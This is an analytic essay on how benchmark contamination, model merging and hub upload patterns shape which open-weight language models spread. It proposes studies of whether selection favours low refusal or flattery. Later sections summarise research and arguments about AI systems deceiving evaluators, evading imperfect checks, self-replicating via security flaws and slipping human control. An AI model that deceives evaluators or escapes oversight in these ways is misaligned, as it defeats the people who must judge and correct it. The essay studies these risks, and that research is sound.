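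Merges soon crowded the top of the leaderboard, since anyone could make one by combining high-scoring models, without training anything. In *Brainstorming*, a forum thread from about December 2023, the user xxyyy123 complained that merges and models tuned on pairs of better and worse answers now held the top ranks at every model size.

Some of these merges were probably better models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that merging several fine-tunes could produce a model that beat the base model and every parent, whereas fewer than half of the single fine-tunes beat their base. However, it measured this on many of the leaderboard's tests.

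The gains on the leaderboard were also uneven. A reply to xxyyy123 listed how many points the best fine-tune for each test had gained over Mistral-7B: 35.3 on GSM8K, 30.6 on TruthfulQA, 13.1 on ARC, 5.1 on HellaSwag, 4.2 on Winogrande and 1.1 on MMLU. GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for nearly three quarters of the total. Training on other math problems can legitimately improve a GSM8K score, but these were also the two tests whose questions had ended up in training data.

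### Contamination in family trees

Contamination occurs when a model trains on questions that are later used to test it. It can happen by accident, because fine-tuning datasets contain hundreds of thousands of examples from many sources. A user reported in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* that two popular datasets included TruthfulQA questions. A Hugging Face employee then tested the suspected models and confirmed they were contaminated.

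Another user in the discussion traced the ancestry of ten suspected models in the leaderboard's top 20. Two had used a cleaned version of the data or descended from a model that had. Of the other eight, one had itself been trained on a contaminated dataset, and the rest apparently descended from it, although the pages of two had disappeared and the user was relying on memory. This is the pattern one would expect if contamination spreads mainly by descent.

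The most influential case involved Marcoroni-7B-v3, a fine-tune that scored five points higher on TruthfulQA than its parent. According to *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, people used it in many merges before its maker deleted it. Hugging Face never officially flagged it, so its contamination remains a strong suspicion. One line of descent ran as follows:

Marcoroni-7B-v3 → Marcoro14-7B-slerp → distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp → Beagle14-7B → NeuralBeagle14-7B → supermario_v1.

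The last model in this line is a merge from *Language Models are Super Mario*, a research paper about merging. Deleting Marcoroni did not affect its descendants. The developer of Marcoro14 and both Beagle models wrote that he was embarrassed to have unknowingly spread contaminated models, and that the leaderboard should flag all of them. Many people had built on his work because his teaching materials on building language models were popular.

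### Selection for the score

Uploaders seem to have favored high-scoring models for merging. In the Marcoroni discussion, a Hugging Face maintainer said the community adopts a top-scoring model almost instantly. Users in the earlier discussion described people merging the highest scorers, fine-tuning the results on more contaminated data and merging again, until some merges contained eight or more models. Nobody appears to have measured how strongly a model's score predicted its number of offspring.

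If the effect was real, it was selection and not a measurement error like false downloads, because contamination changes the weights and offspring inherit them. To see what such selection favours, divide a model's score s into its ability a, meaning its expected score on new questions of the same kind, and its inflation b:

s = a + b.

Suppose a and b are unrelated and follow bell curves, and developers choose parents only by s. The average advantage of the chosen parents then divides between the two parts in proportion to their variances:

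(advantage in a) / (advantage in b) = Var(a) / Var(b).

If ability has a standard deviation of 2 points and inflation one of 4, their variances are 4 and 16, so parents that score 5 points above average will be only 1 point above average in ability and 4 points above in inflation. If their offspring inherit both fully, leaderboard scores will rise by 5 points, but ability will rise by only 1. If developers could measure ability directly and selected the same fraction of models as parents, ability would rise by 2.2 points.

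Merging a contaminated parent with a clean one would dilute the score inflation, as it would anything else that only one parent has learned. But people who merge the two highest scorers will often pick two contaminated parents, and then the inflation isn't diluted. Biologists call this assortative mating, in which individuals with similar traits pair up more often than they would by chance.

Models do not inherit their ancestors' scores perfectly. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) predicted the leaderboard scores of models derived from a common base. When it averaged the scores of models in the same lineage, its predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with the real scores. A method that combined lineage with patterns in many models' answers reached 0.72. Averaging worked comparatively well for specialised knowledge and complex reasoning, but poorly for following instructions, which fine-tuning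 and merging change more.

Score inflation can also build up when no model has trained on the test questions. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a model that could solve 70 per cent of such problems will typically score about 1.3 points above or below 70. The luckiest of 1,000 equally able models would score about 4 points too high if their errors were independent, but the excess would be somewhat smaller in practice because related models make similar mistakes. A fine-tune of the luckiest model has similar weights and is tested on the same questions, so it will tend to inherit the lucky answers.

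*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) measures score inflation regardless of its cause. Its method predicts a model's benchmark score from its score on a comparable test, using about 20 other models to adjust for difficulty, and treats any large excess as contamination. The paper examined the three highest-ranked models with seven billion parameters on the leaderboard of 4 May 2024. All three scored about 7 points higher on GSM8K than predicted from newly generated questions of the same kind. They also scored more than 10 points higher on GSM8K, HellaSwag and ARC than predicted from other tests of similar skills, but this evidence is weaker because tests of the same skill can differ in format. The paper suggests that the cause could be selection among thousands of models, made worse by people who choose their merge settings by benchmark score.

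One uploader in the Marcoroni discussion defended the top models, reasonably arguing that a few leaked mathematics questions could not explain a two-point gain on ARC and that users could tell the models had improved. The developer of the Beagle models agreed that current merges seemed better than uncontaminated models. Such improvement is compatible with selection for the score, which still raises ability, though inefficiently, whenever ability contributes to the score.

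### Contaminated base models

Contamination can also begin in a family's base model. Mistral-7B-v0.1, the ancestor of many leaderboard merges, scored 39 per cent on GSM8K, but Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from its performance on new questions that it should have scored about 31 per cent. Part of the inflation in the top merges' scores may therefore predate the leaderboard.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found a much worse case in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Baidu. After answering a test question, the model wrote out the next questions in the test, with their answers. In one coding problem it reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96 per cent of the problems in the coding test HumanEval and 80 per cent of those in GSM8K.

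ERNIE had the highest average of four base models on 20 benchmarks, at 85.2 per cent. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, because ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. Its real ability could be anywhere between the two figures, so its rank is uncertain. A developer who chose a base model by the published average would have picked ERNIE, and every fine-tune would have started from the contaminated weights. Comparing the fine-tunes would not reveal the problem, because they would all share it.

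### Flags, new tests and closure

The leaderboard's operators flagged contaminated models and hid them by default. A maintainer explained on Hugging Face that they checked reports by hand because an automatic process would have let people flag a competitor's model. The operators also began to require a model card and a licence tag, but had no good way to make uploaders declare a model's parents or training data.

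For a time, the leaderboard's default view also hid merges. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 objected that this grouped honest merges with flagged and deleted models. Hiding merges also gave uploaders a reason not to label them, which would make the family records less complete. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit later reported unlabelled merges, and the leaderboard's operators offered to flag any that people found.

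In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests on its leaderboard with harder ones. It said that models had reached human level on some of the old tests and that GSM8K and TruthfulQA were contaminated. According to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, some models moved as many as 59 places. The new version let users vote on which submissions to test first and highlighted models that the community and staff considered useful.

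The leaderboard's operators had noticed that a high rank did not guarantee use. Some top-ranked models came from more than 20 successive fine-tunes and merges, but the most used models were usually new base models from large developers. A high score may therefore have led people competing for rank to build many derivatives of a model without making it popular with anyone else.

In March 2025 burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face that the leaderboard had been retired. It had evaluated over 11,000 models, according to Hugging Face's evaluation team.

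### Testing many variants and publishing the best

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous models' answers, rather than by scores on fixed questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private variants there and published only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

This practice inflates scores even if the variants are all equally good. If each variant's measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, chance will put the highest of 27 ratings about 20 points above the true rating on average.

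LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer may test variants and that doing so has little effect on scores. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The reply is convincing about gains from luck, because each new vote tests the model again. Within each version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the questions stayed the same, so a model that scored well by luck kept its high score, and models derived from it could inherit the advantage.

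New votes do not correct for variants that a developer has tailored to please voters. Testing that helps a company find its best model, which LMArena considers a good thing, benefits other developers only if the company releases that model. LMArena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference, and that it would add the version from Hugging Face separately (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anyone who fine-tuned the public version because of the ranking would have started from different weights than the ones that were ranked. In such a case, the score could increase a model's number of offspring without the offspring inheriting what produced it.

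Singh and colleagues also argue that companies with more models on the site receive more data to train on. They estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2 and 20.4 per cent of all the data, compared with 29.7 per cent for 83 open-weight models combined. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human votes.

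Another dispute is mostly about definitions. LMArena criticises the study for putting open models at 8.8 per cent when the official figure is 40.9 per cent. The study's similar figure of 8.9 per cent covers only models classed as fully open-source. Including other open-weight models brings its total to 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the ranking and several of the study's authors work for Cohere, which enters models in it.

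### Why people upload models

Reputation is one motive for seeking a high score. A participant in xxyyy123's thread listed influence, job offers and investors' money as rewards. When the Open LLM Leaderboard closed, Quazim0t0 thanked its team for providing "a lot of incentive" to make better models, and fondly recalled reaching 112th place. Companies also want publicity. Reiter (2025), in *good leaderboards gamed*, observes that their announcements often ignore the better-designed leaderboards because amazing claims are easier to make with dubious ones.

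Other uploaders provide a service, such as repackagers who convert models on request. Some uploads hardly involve a decision to publish, because training software can save a model to the hub automatically. A developer who tries 30 learning rates this way may upload 30 derivatives of one base model.

These reasons for uploading affect selection differently. Uploaders who want a high rank will look for high-scoring parents, and so select for the score. Automatic saving multiplies the offspring of whichever model a developer was using. Payment for uploads could produce even more offspring, and the payer might choose the parent.

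### Spam and swarm uploads

Mass uploads have already distorted one published result. Lambert and Brand write that Qwen became developers' first choice as a base model as early as June 2024. But their minimum-download filter did not remove that month's spike in Qwen derivatives, which they attribute mostly to spam, and Meta's share of new derivatives did not peak until August. Qwen's lasting rise therefore probably began after the release of Qwen2.5 in September.

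A different kind of mass upload came from RL Swarm, a project that the company Gensyn runs on a test network. Participants fine-tune small models on their own computers while exchanging data with one another. One starting point was Gensyn's *Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct*, an unmodified copy of an Alibaba model. The copy's parent tag names Qwen2.5-0.5B, so on the family tree it looks like a sibling of the model it duplicates.

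Swarm participants' models have names that combine a base model's name with three random words, such as "playful_shiny_fish". One Hugging Face account has 12 models, and the ten most recent come from the swarm. Those ten use four such word combinations and three small Qwen models as base models. Another account updated six swarm models within two days, and each had two to four downloads.

Nobody appears to have published a total for these uploads. In its model card, Gensyn invites people to join the test network but does not mention a reward. People often join such networks hoping to receive digital tokens later, but it is unclear how many swarm participants joined for this reason or what they received.

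### How a reward scheme could distort fitness

Suppose 200 developers each publish one fine-tune of base model A and 300 others each publish one of base model B. A company then rewards people for fine-tuning A, and 500 participants publish 20 fine-tunes each. A now has 10,200 derivatives and B has 300. A looks 34 times as fit as B, even though more of the unrewarded developers chose B.

A researcher could try several filters. In a hypothetical case, 60 per cent of ordinary fine-tunes and 20 per cent of rewarded ones get more than five downloads, and 10 per cent of ordinary fine-tunes but no rewarded ones have offspring. The 20 per cent figure is close to the share in the two swarm accounts, where three of the 14 models with a visible download count had more than five.

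| Derivatives counted | A | B | A's fitness relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,200 | 300 | 34 |
| Those with more than five downloads | 2,120 | 180 | 11.8 |
| One per uploader | 700 | 300 | 2.3 |
| One per uploader, if it has more than five downloads | 614 | 180 | 3.4 |
| Those with derivatives of their own | 20 | 30 | 0.67 |

Only the last filter recovers the true ratio of 0.67. Requiring downloads removes most rewarded uploads, but it also removes many ordinary ones, including specialised models that few people need. Counting each uploader once works better, but a laboratory with 20 serious models counts no more than someone with a single test upload. One person with many accounts can also defeat this filter.

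Combining the two filters works worse than counting uploaders alone. Someone who publishes 20 models has a 99 per cent chance that at least one will get more than five downloads, so the download filter keeps nearly all the participants but removes 40 per cent of the ordinary developers.

Counting only derivatives with offspring removes the whole effect in this example, but leaves 50 models out of 10,500. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio is then about 0.4 to 1.2, so a researcher could not tell which base model developers preferred. With the 500 ordinary fine-tunes, it would have been about 0.56 to 0.80. The filter also discards most of what people use, since models with two or more rounds of derivation receive only 7 per cent of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. It would fail if participants continued training from their own earlier uploads, because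 those uploads would then have offspring.

Removing uploads by name is simpler when the scheme is known. All the swarm models in the two accounts have "Gensyn-Swarm" in their names, so a researcher could exclude them without losing any ordinary fine-tunes. Schemes without such a label are harder to find. A user of the leaderboard's forum on Hugging Face suggested comparing digital fingerprints of the files to find duplicates. This would catch exact copies such as Gensyn's, but even a little training changes the fingerprint.

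Rewarded uploads are still real offspring if their weights have changed, and a reward scheme can produce real selection. Gensyn's participants trained on their own machines, and the models in the two accounts have between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Small models leave more offspring under such a scheme, much as a drought can favour finches with deep beaks. But if one company chose the base model, the 10,000 rewarded uploads in the example are evidence of only one choice.

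## Tests that could separate selection from its rivals, and what they would say about AI risk

Whether traits spread by selection or for other reasons bears on a well-known argument about AI risk. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will favour selfish AI agents. He calls an agent selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. An agent that is hard to switch off because its owner's business depends on it would count.

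The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones.
3. Some kinds of system spread more than others.
4. Selection under these conditions usually favours selfish traits.
5. Competition between companies and between countries will overpower efforts to select safe systems instead.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of them if they are also more intelligent than people. He also makes some specific predictions. For example, systems that tell users what they want to hear may spread, because people reward answers they believe to be right.

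The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions, but Hendrycks interprets the second loosely, counting any resemblance between successive systems, even if a developer only reused some training data or imitated a competitor. Hub records can test the narrower claim that models inherit traits along with their parents' weights. His scenario of lost control also assumes that AI systems will act to get themselves copied, and that the leading companies' closed models will evolve in the same way as other models.

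| Claim | Can hub data test it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring inherit their parents' traits | Yes | Researchers can test both generations |
| Some traits lead to more descendants | Yes | Researchers can compare similar models that differ in the trait |
| Selection favours traits that harm people | No | Data on one trait cannot establish a general tendency, or how much harm the trait does |
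| Systems act to secure their own copying | No | A model on a hub is a stored file that people and their software copy |
| Closed frontier models follow the same course | No | Their developers publish neither weights nor family records |

### Natural selection or domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because people rarely let aggressive dogs breed. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and AI systems meet this standard. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. It is easy to show that AI systems evolve in the broad sense, which includes breeding, but the tendency towards selfishness comes from natural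 selection in the narrow sense, without a breeder.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection and replies that competition limits what breeders can choose, because a company that selects for safety may lose to one that selects for performance. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition because customers and regulators demanded it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and even its developers understand it poorly. They also warn that domesticated systems can be dangerous, as dogs bred for fighting are.

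The dispute therefore depends largely on what the people who choose AI systems want, and hub data can help show this. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that seem selfish or deceitful, so such systems should leave fewer descendants, whereas Hendrycks expects competition to give them more descendants.

People may also get AI traits they did not choose. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 AI agents on arithmetic problems over 25 rounds. All used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, there was no fine for wrong answers, but each token of output cost one unit, so an agent that used the initial average of 309 tokens would go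 bankrupt in five rounds. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one, using an altered copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

Over ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, average use fell from 309 tokens to 160, and the share of correct answers fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Agents that worked through the problems used more tokens, so the market charged them more, although it did not reward wrong answers. Surviving instructions included "Silence is mandatory". When the market penalised wrong answers instead, accuracy rose to 94 per cent.

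A real customer would soon notice a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor systems are less likely to succeed where people check the work, but point out that people often do not or cannot check it. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, notes that dog breeders also judged animals by their outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. This shows that breeding can work without such understanding, but not that it always does, and Boudry and Friederich mention potato breeders who accidentally produced poisonous varieties.

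### Five research designs

Researchers studying selection have to compare models that differ in a trait but are otherwise as similar as possible. They could do this in several ways.

| Design | Comparison | Data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings from one month | Fine-tunes of the same parent that differ in the trait | Parent tags, upload dates and tests of behaviour | Uploaders may differ in skill or fame |
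| One uploader | Models from one account that differ in the trait | Account names and tests of behaviour | Few accounts publish both kinds of model |
| Rule changes | The same models before and after a change in ranking or counting | Regular snapshots of ranks, counts and derivatives | Other things may change at the same time |
| Randomised display | Models that the hub shows in random positions | Logs that link visits to later uploads | Only the hub can run the experiment |
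| Chance-only baseline | The real result and results after shuffling the trait among models | The data from any other design | It tests for luck but not for other causes |

The best test would compare fine-tunes of the same parent that one person uploaded in the same month, which would rule out differences in base model, uploader reputation and age. Such cases are probably rare, and the uploader may still have promoted one model more than another.

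Leaderboard rule changes can help separate the effect of a model's rank from the effect of its quality on how often developers fine-tune it. When the Open LLM Leaderboard adopted new tests in June 2024, some models' ranks changed sharply although their weights stayed the same. Suppose that after the change, new fine-tunes per month dropped from 12 to 9 for models that rose in rank and from 12 to 4 for models that fell. Both groups would have declined as they aged, but the group that rose would have lost five fewer fine-tunes per month. Developers may also have learned more about the models' abilities from the new tests, so rank might not explain the whole difference.

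The leaderboard closed in March 2025, so researchers could also run its tests themselves on models released before and after that date. If high scores predicted many offspring only while the leaderboard was open, its publicity was probably the reason. If they still predicted offspring after it closed, developers were probably responding to ability or something that goes with it. Other rankings could confuse the result by publicizing high-scoring models in the leaderboard's place.

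A change in how a hub counts downloads would also be useful, because it would alter the recorded popularity of some models without altering their actual use. If models whose recorded totals rose then gained more fine-tunes than others, developers were probably responding to the displayed numbers or to lists sorted by them.

A hub could measure the effect of position more reliably by shuffling its lists for some visitors, much as the Music Lab experiment did with songs. In the shuffled lists, models with and without a trait would have equally good positions on average, so any difference in their number of offspring would need an explanation other than position. The experiment would have to be large. If one visit in 1,000 leads to a fine-tune, detecting a 20 per cent increase in that rate would take about 400,000 visits in each group.

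Researchers without access to a hub's lists could randomise the trait instead. They could train versions of one model that differ mainly in how much they flatter users, publish them from similar new accounts and count each version's derivatives. However, unknown accounts attract little attention, and testing refusals this way would mean publishing unsafe models.

For any of these comparisons, the researcher needs to know how large a difference luck could produce. Suppose one of ten siblings has 40 offspring and the other nine have one each. The successful sibling and four others rarely refuse harmful requests, so these five average 8.8 offspring and the other five average 1. This family provides no evidence of selection against refusals, because if the researcher shuffles the refusal rates among the siblings, one group will average 8.8 and the other 1 every time. Shuffling within many such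 families, thousands of times, shows how often luck alone would produce a difference as large as the real one. It also preserves the inequality that cumulative advantage creates, which a simulation with equally popular models would not.

As a baseline, Pilgrim and colleagues also ran their experiment without a market. In each round they removed two agents at random and gave their replacements altered instructions from randomly chosen parents. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent, perhaps because the model that rewrote the instructions tended to make them more elaborate, though with only ten runs the rise could also have been luck. Either way, accuracy reached 94 per cent in the market that fined wrong answers, so 27 points would be attributed to selection when measured against this baseline, instead of 57 when measured against the starting value.

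The baseline also shows how unequal families can become by chance. Without selection, an average of 6.7 of the 20 original lineages survived, and the largest made up 32 per cent of the final population. In the market that charged for tokens, the largest made up 93 per cent. A dominant lineage is therefore evidence of selection only if it is larger than chance would usually make it.

### A study of refusals in full

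Researchers could study refusals by combining the comparison of siblings with a chance-only baseline. For six months, they would download every new fine-tune of a language model with one to ten billion parameters soon after its upload, so that later deletions don't remove unsuccessful models from the sample. They would check the parent tags against the weights and then draw 2,000 models, in groups of at least four siblings from the same month, from as many base families as possible. At 15 gigabytes each, these models would take up about 30 terabytes. Most would probably never have offspring, but researchers would need them to see how successful models differ from unsuccessful ones.

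Each model would be given 500 harmful requests, 500 harmless requests that sound harmful, to detect excessive refusals, and a short test to detect damage to its general ability. For a model that refuses half the harmful requests, the standard error of the measured refusal rate would be about 2 percentage points. If the models' true refusal rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, this noise would reduce the estimated slope of offspring's refusal rates on their parents' by about 2 per cent.

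The researchers would measure a model's fitness by counting the other accounts that publish a fine-tune, adapter or merge of it within a year. The parents of a merge would share the credit equally. The count would leave out quantizations, known reward schemes and the uploader's own later versions. The researchers would then give the offspring the same tests as the parents.

To estimate selection, they could use the regression

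log E(w_i) = α_g + β z_i + γ x_i,

where E(w_i) is the expected number of offspring of model i, z_i is its refusal rate in tens of percentage points, and x_i stands for other properties it had at upload, such as its ability and its uploader's number of followers. The constant α_g is the same for all siblings in group g, so the regression compares models only with their siblings. If β is −0.2, a model that refuses 10 points more often than an otherwise similar sibling has 0.82 times as many expected offspring. Groups in which no model has offspring contribute nothing to the estimate of β.

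The researchers should run the regression both with and without x, because β includes the effects of anything that tends to accompany refusals when x is left out, and is closer to the effect of refusals themselves when x is included. They should not control for likes and trending scores recorded after the upload. If people like a model because it rarely refuses, those likes may be part of how its refusal rate affects its offspring, and controlling for them would hide that part of the effect.

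Another regression gives the slope by comparing the offspring's refusal rates with their parents'. Suppose the sampled models refuse 70 per cent of harmful requests on average, but 64 per cent when each model is weighted by its number of offspring. Selection has then lowered the parents' average by 6 points. If the slope is 0.5, this lowers the offspring's average by 3 points. If the offspring refuse only 52 per cent, the total fall is 18 points, and the other 15 would have occurred even if all the parents had left equal numbers of offspring. Cross-fostering could then show how much of the slope comes from shared training data or uploaders.

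Success is so unequal on hubs that even 2,000 models might be too few. If the opportunity for selection is 50, luck would typically move the parents' average by

15 × √(50 / 1,999) ≈ 2.4 points,

so an effect would need to be about 5 points to stand out. Detecting an effect of 1 point would take about 45,000 independent models. Counting accounts instead of uploads should help.

| Result | Most likely interpretation |
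|---|---|
| In most families, siblings that refuse less have more offspring, even when one person uploaded them, and the offspring inherit part of the difference | Selection against refusals |
| Families that refuse less have more offspring, but siblings do not differ | Another difference between the base models |
| Siblings differ, but models from the same uploader do not | Differences between uploaders |
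| The difference disappears after controlling for ability | Selection for ability, which also changes refusals |
| Siblings that refuse less have more offspring, but the slope is zero | Selection among the parents with no lasting effect |
| Offspring refuse less than their parents, but refusals do not affect the number of offspring | Transmission bias |
| The estimate of β is too imprecise to distinguish from zero | No conclusion |

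Strong selection against refusals would show that a safety measure can reduce a model's reproduction. It would not settle the dispute between Hendrycks and his critics, though, because many developers remove refusals on purpose, and Boudry could reasonably call that breeding for a trait the developers want.

Measuring flattery would be a better test of their disagreement. Researchers could ask a model factual questions, tell it that they believe a wrong answer, and record how often it abandons a correct answer. Developers rarely look for a base model that does this, but they may prefer one without realising why. If such models had more offspring than their siblings, a harmful trait would be spreading without anyone having chosen it, as Hendrycks predicts. If they had fewer, that would support the domestication view for this trait. Either result would apply only to open-weight models.

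The tests could also influence safety policy. If refusals decline mainly because of transmission bias, making refusals harder to remove in fine-tuning should help. If selection is the main cause, a hub could change which models it promotes in its lists.

### Why millions of models are not millions of observations

Related models do not provide independent evidence. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein illustrated the problem in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985) with 40 imaginary species, half descended from one recent ancestor and half from another. If the two ancestors happened to differ in two traits, a graph of all 40 species will show a strong correlation between the traits, even if the traits have changed independently ever since. The 40 species provide little more evidence of a correlation than two would.

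The same can happen with models. Suppose 1,000 fine-tunes of one base model refuse about 60 per cent of harmful requests and have four offspring each, while 1,000 fine-tunes of another refuse about 80 per cent and have two each. An ordinary regression would treat these as 2,000 independent cases and show a highly significant effect of refusal rate on number of offspring. But there are only two independent cases, the base models, and any difference between them in size, licence or fame could also explain the result.

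Felsenstein's solution was to compare differences that arose separately. A biologist subtracts the trait values of two closely related species, since any difference must have appeared after their lines split, then replaces the pair with an estimate of their ancestor and repeats this through the tree. Forty species provide 39 differences, which are independent if the traits changed at random along each branch and the biologist adjusts for branch length. On a hub, researchers can often test the ancestor instead of estimating it. But the method does not handle merged models, and changes in different branches may share a cause, such as one account using the same tool on many base families.

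A rough formula shows how much information such a sample loses. If n models belong to families of m models each, and members of a family have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 100,000 fine-tunes in 50 equal families and a correlation of 0.3, this is only about 166. Real families are far less equal, since a few dozen base models account for most of the fine-tunes that Bhandari and colleagues counted.

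Comparing siblings removes average differences between families, but the effect of refusals may still vary by family. Researchers should therefore cluster standard errors by family and repeat the analysis without each large family in turn. If the effect disappears without Qwen, the finding is about Qwen rather than models in general. Pilgrim and colleagues similarly based their main tests on ten runs of each condition rather than on their experiment's 1,751 agents, because agents within a run were related. Researchers studying a hub can't compare runs this way because they have only one.

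### When agents choose models

So far, people have made most of the choices that determine which models leave descendants. This may be changing, since Hugging Face reported in 2026 that coding agents are becoming a source of traffic on its hub. A person might ask an agent to build a program that sorts invoices, and the agent might find, download and fine-tune a model to do it. The person might never learn which base model the agent used.

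Shared coding agents could weaken Boudry's argument that people with different aims will pull models in different directions. If many people use the same agent, its tendencies could lead it to choose the same base model each time, even when their aims differ. Researchers would then have to treat those choices as closely related, like uploads from one account.

Agents would also be easier to study than people. A researcher could run a randomised display experiment without the hub's help by giving the same agent a task thousands of times, shuffling the list of available models and varying what their cards say. The researcher could also compare agents built on different models. If agents built on Qwen chose Qwen models more often than other agents did for the same tasks, AI systems would be favouring their own relatives, intentionally or not. Hub records would help more if they showed whether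 a person or an agent had chosen the parent model. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) makes the related proposal that developers of high-impact agents should have to keep lineage records of their adapters, merges, instructions and memories.

An agent that chooses a model for its user's task still works under human direction. Boudry and Friederich think the serious danger would begin if AI systems "went feral" by copying themselves without supervision. Even then, they argue, intelligent systems might plan their own evolution rather than undergo blind selection. Müller and colleagues think this danger is closer and cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. Boudry is less worried but supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

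Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticised Hendrycks for reaching extreme conclusions without a formal model. Several researchers have since built models in which people's responses affect AI reproduction. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) distinguish aligned copies of an AI system, which spend some of their resources on helping people, from self-directed copies, which spend everything on reproduction. Copies in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect them all. If people prefer to restore the aligned copies, helping people acts as a kind of insurance against such failures.

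A simplified example shows how this works. In a normal generation, each self-directed copy leaves three copies and each aligned copy leaves two. In one generation out of five, a failure strikes, after which each aligned copy leaves one and the self-directed copies leave none. If a share f of the lineage is aligned, its long-run growth per generation is

(3 − f)^0.8 × f^0.2.

Growth is highest, at 1.82, when 60 per cent of copies are aligned, compared with 1.74 for a fully aligned lineage. A fully self-directed lineage dies out at the first failure. But if people mistake self-directed copies for aligned ones and restore them so often that each leaves an average of 0.43 copies or more after a failure, the lineage grows fastest with no aligned copies.

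Lo and Zhao find that AI systems' ability to restore themselves has a similar effect. People may also stop distinguishing between the two kinds of copy, because doing so takes effort while everyone shares the benefits. Harsh penalties for self-directed behaviour are not a simple solution, because when checks are imperfect, evading them can be more rewarding than complying. Even if selection keeps some copies aligned, there may be too few of them for people to survive.

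Two other models also suggest that much depends on how well people judge AI systems. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators helps an AI system reproduce more than its real usefulness alone would, selection will favour both deception and usefulness. He suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. Contaminated benchmarks show that such tasks must also be hard to cheat on.

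Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of models whose "beliefs" each had a test score and a true value to the world. When the two were unrelated, the share of beliefs that scored well but did harm rose from an expected 25 per cent to 35 per cent. When they matched perfectly, there were no such beliefs. Stronger selection sped up the process but hardly changed this share. Stricter selection therefore helps little if the test measures the wrong thing.

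These models assume that people judge AI systems with a certain accuracy, which hub data could help estimate. Researchers could test whether a model's number of offspring depends more on its measured refusal rate or on the refusal behaviour described in its model card. If developers choose models based on the card even when it is wrong, they are selecting for the description rather than the behaviour. Repeating the test on models chosen by coding agents would show whether agents judge models more accurately than developers do.
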